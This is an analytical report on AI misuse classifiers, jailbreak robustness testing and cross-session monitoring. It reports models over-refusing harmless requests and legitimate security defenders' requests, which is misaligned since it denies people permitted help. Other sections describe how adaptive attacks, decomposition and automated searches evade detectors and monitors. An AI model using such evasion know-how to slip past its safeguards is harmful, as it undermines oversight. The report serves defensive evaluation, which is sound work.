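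A classifier can flag fewer prompts because it has become more accurate or because its rules have become more permissive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users are now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. To tell how much the classifier itself improved, an outsider would need its detection and false positive rates with the rules held constant.

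### OpenAI's topic filter and Google's probes

OpenAI also uses a cascade. A fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model judges the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first check, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

Recognising a prompt's subject is easier than recognising an attack, so a topic filter should miss fewer attacks, as long as the attacker can't disguise the subject. But it also sends harmless prompts, such as biology homework, to the reasoning model. That model therefore has more to process, and the accuracy of the whole system depends mainly on it.

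Google's approach is closer to Anthropic's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini. The study covered only prompts and left answers for future work. The main difficulty was prompt length. A prompt to Gemini can contain a million tokens, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

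Probes that learned from short prompts often failed on long ones:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe using only its highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Probe using its highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
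| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging the scores of a million tokens hides a harmful request that takes up only a few dozen. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but among so many tokens, a few harmless ones will score high by chance. The best compromise was to average the scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and take the highest average. Anthropic's 16-token smoothing uses the same idea.

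When calculating the overall error, Kramár and colleagues counted a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They counted a false flag on a harmless cybersecurity question less heavily than a missed attack, so security professionals have to accept more false alarms than other users.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's score. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to the second classifier and keeps the probe's score as part of the result.

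The selected probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

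## How much of a user's intent can be read from a request?

Suppose two people send an AI service the same message: "Staff log in with a password and a texted code, and the help desk resets both by phone. How does a system like this usually fail?" One of them runs the computer systems at a hospital and wants to fix the weak points. The other wants to steal the hospital's patient records. A classifier could try to infer four things from the message:

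| Inference | In this example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Login security | In the request |
| Capability an answer would give | Knowledge of the usual weak points | In the request and the answer |
| Stated purpose | None | In the request, if the user gives one, true or false |
| Actual purpose | Repair or theft | In the user's mind, with only indirect traces elsewhere |

People often use "intent" to cover several things at once, including the topic of a request, the capability an answer would give the user, and the user's actual purpose. A list of forbidden words detects only the topic. A classifier that scores the answer along with the prompt gives better evidence about capability, because its input includes what the answer contains. Neither method provides direct evidence of the user's actual purpose.

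A classifier that receives only the text gives both messages the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. Suppose 10,000 people send this message and 20 of them are thieves. Flagging everyone would stop the 20 thieves along with 9,980 honest people. Flagging a random half would stop about 10 thieves and 4,990 honest people, so the detection rate and the false positive rate would both be about 50%. A larger model or more training data can't improve on this, because the most the classifier can learn from the text is that 0.2% of the people who send it are thieves.

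Real requests are rarely identical, and differences in wording contain information about intent, but a thief who knows about the classifier has an incentive to write like an administrator.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A classifier that relies too heavily on a request's topic will block the administrator. Researchers measure this error with collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 of them, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger and includes 1,319 especially hard prompts. Current models answer nearly everything in XSTest but still refuse many requests in the newer collections.

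Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the prompts from ten collections to six models in August 2026. Most of the prompts were harmless, but three of the collections contain harmful requests. Two other models graded each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed. Jordan also counted blocks by the provider's classifier separately from refusals that the model wrote itself. The table gives percentages of harmless prompts:

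| Collection | Opus 5, blocked by classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | Haiku 4.5, refused by model | GPT-5.6 sol, refused by model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (2023) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts (2024) | 17.4 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| FalseReject (2025) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| EVOREFUSE (2025) | 10.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

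The classifier caused nearly three quarters of Opus 5's wrongful refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts, so retraining the model would address only the smaller share of them.

Across all ten collections, the classifier blocked about 9% of the prompts labelled harmless and about 22% of those labelled harmful (the latter calculated from Jordan's figures). The 22% is not a fair detection rate, because Anthropic aims its classifiers at a few subjects and Opus 5 itself refused most of the other harmful prompts. The 9% is more informative because it suggests that the classifier reacts strongly to subjects that look dangerous, although Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these blocks as a safety margin. As usual with such tests, the rate in ordinary traffic should be far lower.

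Models' refusals seem to depend more on capability than on topic. Jordan took 265 requests that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same subject. The model answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected by chance.

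This is encouraging for operators because the request and the answer contain evidence about capability. But it doesn't settle the hospital example, where both people want the explanation.

### Does it help to state a purpose?

The administrator could add "I run IT at a hospital". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when honest users do this. It uses 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose and every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

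The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or watered-down help as a refusal. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of the other requests.

Students may have mentioned permission mainly when their request sounded alarming, which would explain some of the gap in refusal rates. Campbell and colleagues checked this by rewriting the refused requests without the claim. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusal more likely. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of permission with words like "exploit", but there were only about ten such requests, judging by their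 other percentages.

A model may be right to distrust claims of permission. Anyone can make one, so it is evidence of good intent only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. About 6% of the students' requests included such a claim. If 12% of attackers' requests did, the claim would double the odds that a request came from an attacker, and extra suspicion would be justified. The competition data contain no attackers' requests to the models, so we can't tell from them whether the suspicion catches attackers.

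Jordan found that Haiku 4.5 refused borderline requests about as often when the wording gave them a socially useful purpose (74.8%) as when it gave them a selfish one (76.5%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

### Purposes that the text hid

The opposite error is to accept a harmful request because it looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes several operations that the company shut down. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to request quotes for magnetic sensors and said that the customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic believes that the goods he sought were likely for Russian government and defence customers. It found the case hard to detect because each quote request or supplier search looked mundane. (Some harm appears only when someone combines several answers, which is a separate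 problem.)

In another case, an app studio advertised its dating apps as fully human but ran more than 4,700 AI personas on them, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A classifier would have needed information about the studio's advertising to detect the deception.

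### The biology cases

The same publication includes five cases from biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

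A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. But Anthropic points out that knowing what the gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to strengthen a virus.

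The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

Anthropic closed the accounts it found but says it does not claim the scientists intended harm. The formal reason for closing the venom and toxin researchers' accounts was that they had used Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic was concerned by the combination of sensitive work and efforts to hide where the users were and what the work was for.

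It is debatable how much that combination proves. A scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever they study. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Asking for vague progress reports is more suspicious, though research groups also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't weigh the evidence themselves because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

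Scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even perfect knowledge of those researchers' intentions would have revealed no intent to build weapons.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields such as biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

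### Verified access

These programmes collect evidence about the person instead of the text. Among the 10,000 people with the login question, if 95% of the administrators and 5% of the thieves can pass a check of identity and employment, about 9,481 administrators and one thief will pass. The provider can answer that group with little worry. The other 19 thieves and 499 administrators will fail. Blocking everyone who fails would stop nearly all the thieves, but 26 of every 27 people blocked would be administrators.

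OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announces the expansion of the company's security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who verify their identity face fewer safeguards on dual-use work, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them.

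Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Independent researchers can get only the Defense level. Cycode, a security company that joined, explains that Anthropic adjusts restrictions for members only in the dual-use category and still blocks uses with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware.

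The biology programmes are stricter and mostly serve organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Members must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours and cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms with their credentials. OpenAI can end access without a refund. It first offered its specialised biology model to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened access to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

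Anthropic applies the same idea to a single model. It sold Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, only to trusted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current version, which vetted security professionals and life scientists can use.

Members give up some privacy. Anthropic has required participants in its security programme to let it retain their data, and OpenAI warns that customers whose prompts it doesn't store may face limits. Without records, neither company could check later whether a member had kept to their stated purpose.

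Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' checks on customers, and questions whether it exists for safety or to protect the company from lawsuits. A critic in a WDBO news report objects to value judgments on this scale without democratic oversight. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the same researcher three hours later. It guesses that Anthropic looks for public work linked to a known organisation. If so, a student or a hospital's only technician would find it harder to qualify than a well-known consultant.

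A public record is also imperfect evidence of good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's September cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. And a provider can't know from a check at sign-up who is using the account a month later, which matters if someone steals the password.

### Is "intent classifier" a fair name?

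There is a reasonable case for the term "intent detection", since many abusers state what they want and a classifier that catches them is detecting intent in the ordinary sense. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, but more capable users are careless too. The Russian procurement manager had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. The share of abusers who are this frank is unknown, because those who hide their purpose well are the least likely to be counted.

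A provider can also decide to block requests regardless of their purpose. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, says that the Fable models will continue to block professional biology and drug development questions because of their potential for misuse. Such a rule refuses honest biologists even when their intent is read correctly. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers objected to this kind of restriction when Fable 5 came out, but a more accurate classifier wouldn't answer that objection. The restriction may still be sensible where one successful misuse could kill thousands of people.

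But a classifier that enforces this rule detects topic and capability, not intent, so calling it an intent classifier is misleading. The training data also support this, because the machine-written examples used to train Anthropic's weapons classifiers had no user whose purpose could be labelled. Their labels could only record what the text asked for or provided.

The name "intent classifier" is therefore fair when people reveal their purpose in what they write, but misleading for most dual-use work. A buyer should ask the vendor what the training labels recorded. If they recorded only the content of prompts and answers, the product cannot distinguish the hospital administrator from the thief.

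## How often do intent classifiers fail against attackers who adapt?

An adaptive attacker changes the attack whenever the defence stops it. Most published scores for intent classifiers come from static tests, which count how many attacks from a fixed, old collection the classifier catches. These scores overstate how well the classifier would perform in use. The people who wrote the old attacks were trying to beat an older model, not this classifier, and the classifier's developers may have trained it on the same attacks. A static test also gives each attack only one try.

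Repetition alone greatly improves an attacker's chances. If a classifier catches 99% of attempts and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker who adapts should need fewer attempts, because each refusal gives some information about what to change.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence had let through 2% of the static attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but adaptive attacks on the same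 tasks succeeded 96% of the time.

Four of the 12 were detectors that screen text for prompt injection. An automated attack beat Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much text. At its default threshold, it flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs in Liu's test.

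After each attempt, the automated attacker received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Real attackers often don't see the score, which can reveal small improvements that a refusal alone hides. Nasr and colleagues also allowed the attacker a large amount of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation that would take. The 90% figures therefore apply to a well-equipped attacker and would be too high for an ordinary one.

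Hiding the score doesn't solve the problem. In a separate contest, more than 500 people attacked the defences with limited feedback. They produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, including 123 under the strictest setting. These counts don't give a success rate, and 500 people together are a much stronger opponent than any one of them. The contestants together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

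Many of the successful texts did not look harmful out of context. To catch them, a detector would also have had to flag many more harmless texts, so lowering the threshold alone can't fix this weakness.

### The first tests of Constitutional Classifiers

The detectors in that study are mostly small models that screen incoming text. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are larger, focus on a few dangerous subjects, and check the AI's answers as well as incoming text. Anthropic has tested them mainly through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission.

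In the first test, in 2024, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

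None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five. Partial success matters less for weapons than for most misuse, because an attacker needs help with many steps in a row. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation, but only as an illustration.

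The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not a realistic product. The improved version, which had a much lower refusal rate, faced a static test in that study, with automated attacks instead of people. It blocked about 95% of attack attempts of kinds absent from its training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

The second, in February 2025, was a public demonstration. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The often-repeated result that thousands of hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak therefore applies to the prototype, not the demonstration.

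### Can one vulnerability establish a ranking?

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for four designs. They counted "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The rates and intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
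|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Production system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, but its rate is based on a single event.

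The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events to expect when they occur independently at a constant rate. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* events is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!. For a count of one, the upper limit is the value of *m* at which one event or none would be surprisingly few, with a probability of only 2.5%:

e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 5.57

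The lower limit is the value at which one event or more would be surprisingly many:

1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025, which gives *m* = 0.025

Dividing both by 0.198 million queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28 per million. A rate of 15 per million falls within all four intervals in the table.

A direct comparison helps because two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the production system and the older design were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would tend to divide in proportion to the number of queries each received, and the production system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The same calculation against the two-stage cascade gives 52%, so these counts are little evidence that the production system is less vulnerable than the cascade.

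The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, the chance of seeing so few would be about 4.5%. This is reasonable evidence that judging an answer together with its prompt helped, but there is very little evidence about which of the newer designs is best.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the events aren't fully independent. Someone who finds one vulnerability may quickly find a similar one. The conditions also changed between campaigns. The classifiers protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier, which counts in the production system's favour, but the size of the effect is unknown.

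Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The Poisson upper limit on the discovery rate is about one every 310 hours, and ten people working full time could put in that many hours in a week.

None of the paid participants found an attack on the production system that answered all eight questions. None found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system received about a third as many attack queries as the cascade, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of its robustness.

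Automation can also replace much of the human effort. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search had beaten the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. It used about 660,000 queries ($330) against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 800,000 ($210) against GPT-5.

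### What does a successful attack cost?

An attack success rate doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that UK AISI had broken every system it tested, but the jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later of two models released six months apart.

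Cost per successful attack measures how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt. If each attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so a success costs *c*/*s*. An attack that costs 50 cents a try and works once in 2,000 tries costs $1,000 per success. The attacker may also have to spend money and time on development before the first try. A reusable attack, such as a universal jailbreak, can be cheap per use even if it took months to find, because the attacker spreads the development expense over every later use.

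An easy bypass doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, where random guessing would score 25%. An attacker who needs correct chemistry gains little from the second attack. But the first reduced accuracy much less, so defenders can't count on every bypass making the answers useless.

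Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and compared eight ways of grading the same answers. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models seemed more robust. The experiments were small, but Sharma and colleagues had a related problem in their prototype test, where the participants with the best results had mostly exploited the grading by producing answers that scored well but were not very useful to an attacker.

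The same disagreement came up in public when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A hacker announced a jailbreak within days, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its success rate. By this standard, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 was minor, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in calling jailbreaks of its own models minor, but comparing them with existing tools is still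 the right way to judge harm.

### Independent tests from July 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has used cost to compare companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in July. Their software built 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of mostly public techniques, and experts guided the choice of 500 more. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

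| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The top two rows also show how much skill matters. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The dollar figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

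The $14,000 is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. Timm and colleagues based it on statistical limits on the share of attacks that would work. For example, when 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share could still be about 0.3%. The researchers tested complete systems, so the results don't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the models' own training to refuse.

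This test was large but static. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that learn from the target's responses and left them for later versions. A large supply of ready-made attacks failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test didn't measure what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its testing of GPT-5.5. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK institute had found a jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two teams used different questions and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the tests.

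*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks more directly, using 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Static methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks adapted over several attempts. Many of the ten categories probably fall outside what Anthropic's classifiers cover.

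Companies' own results from this period suggest improvement but are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as progress in the model's own refusals, separate from its classifiers. Since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, its classifiers may have stopped many attacks that the model alone would not have refused, although the two tests used different attacks. In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on its draft scale, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

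No test of this size could show that a very rare failure never happens. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no failures should change an evaluator's mind, given the number of trials and the rate of harm being tested for. An audit of eight test collections found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

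### Are most attackers too unskilled for this to matter?

One argument for intent classifiers is that most people who misuse AI services aren't experts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks beat every detector they tried. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are meant mainly to stop people with limited skill, time and money.

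Suppose 99% of abusers are unskilled, and a classifier stops 95% of them but only 10% of the skilled ones. It would stop about 94% of all abusers. That is an excellent result against spam or crude scams, and tests with adaptive attackers hardly change that assessment. But if abusers are seeking a weapon that could kill thousands, the skilled 1% may account for most of the danger, and the classifier misses 90% of them.

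Skilled and unskilled attackers aren't separate groups, because a skilled attacker can publish a jailbreak that anyone can copy. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the working attacks used components that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. An unskilled attacker can also switch to a weaker service. Grok 4.5 may answer a request that Fable 5 refuses, so a strong classifier on one service protects the public only to the extent that weaker services can't give the same help.

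### Can retraining keep up?

Companies can also retrain a classifier once they know about an attack. Amazon's findings led the US government to restrict Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and by 1 July Anthropic had re-released it with a classifier trained to block the reported technique. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that newer safeguards still stop them.

Retraining can greatly improve a detector's performance on the attacks it learns from. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested detectors on 133 attacks against AI agents that use business software. Llama Guard 3 and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model caught none of them, WildGuard caught 2, and a detector from Protect AI caught 13 while flagging 15 of 110 harmless texts. A new detector trained on attacks of this kind caught 132 and flagged none of the harmless texts.

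But a high score after retraining still only measures performance against known attacks. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Three of the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues worked by training a model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks beat each of them at least 96% of the time.

Like a signature update, retraining happens only after someone has discovered the attack and the company has heard about it. Bounty programmes help by paying people to report jailbreaks, but an attacker who plans to use one has a strong reason to keep it secret. A retrained classifier should at least catch more variants of the attack than an exact signature would.

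Whether retraining is enough depends on how quickly attackers find a new jailbreak and how quickly the company discovers and blocks it. An attacker who needs 30 hours to find one will have a working jailbreak most of the time if the company takes about three weeks to discover and block each one. If finding one takes months, the company can keep the service protected for most of the year, even though every version of the classifier eventually fails.

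## How does monitoring across sessions work, and how much does it help?

An attacker who fails hundreds of times before succeeding leaves hundreds of requests in the service's logs. Unlike a stateless classifier, a stateful monitor uses these requests, so its designers have to decide which ones to consider together.

| Unit | What the monitor combines | How an attack can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The earlier turns of the same exchange | The attacker starts a new conversation |
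| Account | All of one user's conversations | The attacker uses several accounts |
| Cluster | Similar requests from any account | The parts of the attack don't resemble each other |

A wider unit of monitoring is harder to evade, but it also includes more harmless activity, and in a cluster much of that activity comes from unrelated people.

### Counting flags

An operator can start by counting how often a classifier flags each account, and act only after several flags. The table compares harmless users with attackers. Each harmless user sends 1,000 requests, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05%. Each attacker sends 50 harmful requests, and the classifier has a 10% chance of detecting each one.

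| Flags needed before the operator acts | Harmless accounts affected | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 97% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 57% |

Suppose a service has a million such harmless accounts and 100 such attackers. If the operator acts on the first flag, it affects about 393,000 harmless accounts. If it waits for five flags, it affects about 170 harmless accounts and still catches 57 attackers, even though the classifier misses 90% of harmful requests. About one in four of the accounts it acts on then belongs to an attacker.

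This depends on the errors being independent, and they aren't. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group similar conversations, partly to find out where its safety classifiers go wrong. The false flags clustered around particular subjects, including job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Someone who runs a weekly Dungeons & Dragons game could therefore be flagged repeatedly for the same harmless reason.

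In an extreme case, all the false flags might fall on 1% of harmless users. If the overall average stayed at 0.05%, those users would have a false-flag rate of 5%, or 50 per 1,000 requests. Almost all of them would reach five flags. The operator would then act against 10,000 harmless accounts instead of 170, and waiting for a few more flags before acting would hardly reduce that number.

Missed detections also cluster, because attackers reuse wording that works. Counting flags only works if the attack produces some. An attacker who splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless (decomposition) may produce none. To catch this, a monitor has to consider the content of several requests together.

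### Judging a conversation as a whole

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested one detector in two ways on the same conversations. The detector scored each of the user's turns once alone and once together with the user's earlier turns. In both tests, one suspicious turn was enough to flag the whole conversation. When the earlier turns were included, the false positive rate fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful conversations missed from 6.3% to 4.2%.

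The percentages fit a test with 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If so, misses fell only from nine to six, which could easily be chance, while false alarms fell from 42 to 18. The history seems to have helped mainly by making harmless turns look less suspicious. A false positive rate of 22% is still far too high for a public service.

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues presented a monitor for decomposition attacks that checks the whole conversation after every turn and decides whether to stop it. They reported a success rate of 93%. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited this approach in *Breaking the Assumptions*, using 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models, and found that alarms were slightly rarer when the attack had worked. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak (12.1%), compared with 523 of the other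 3,474 (15.1%).

The audit is weaker evidence against cumulative monitoring than these numbers suggest. The original work didn't specify how to add up evidence from turn to turn, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a standard rule known as CUSUM:

*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here *G*ᵢ is the running total after turn *i*, and ℓᵢ is the evidence from that turn, which is positive if the turn's score is more typical of attacks and negative if more typical of harmless conversations. If four turns contribute −0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, the totals are 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. With a threshold of 3, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

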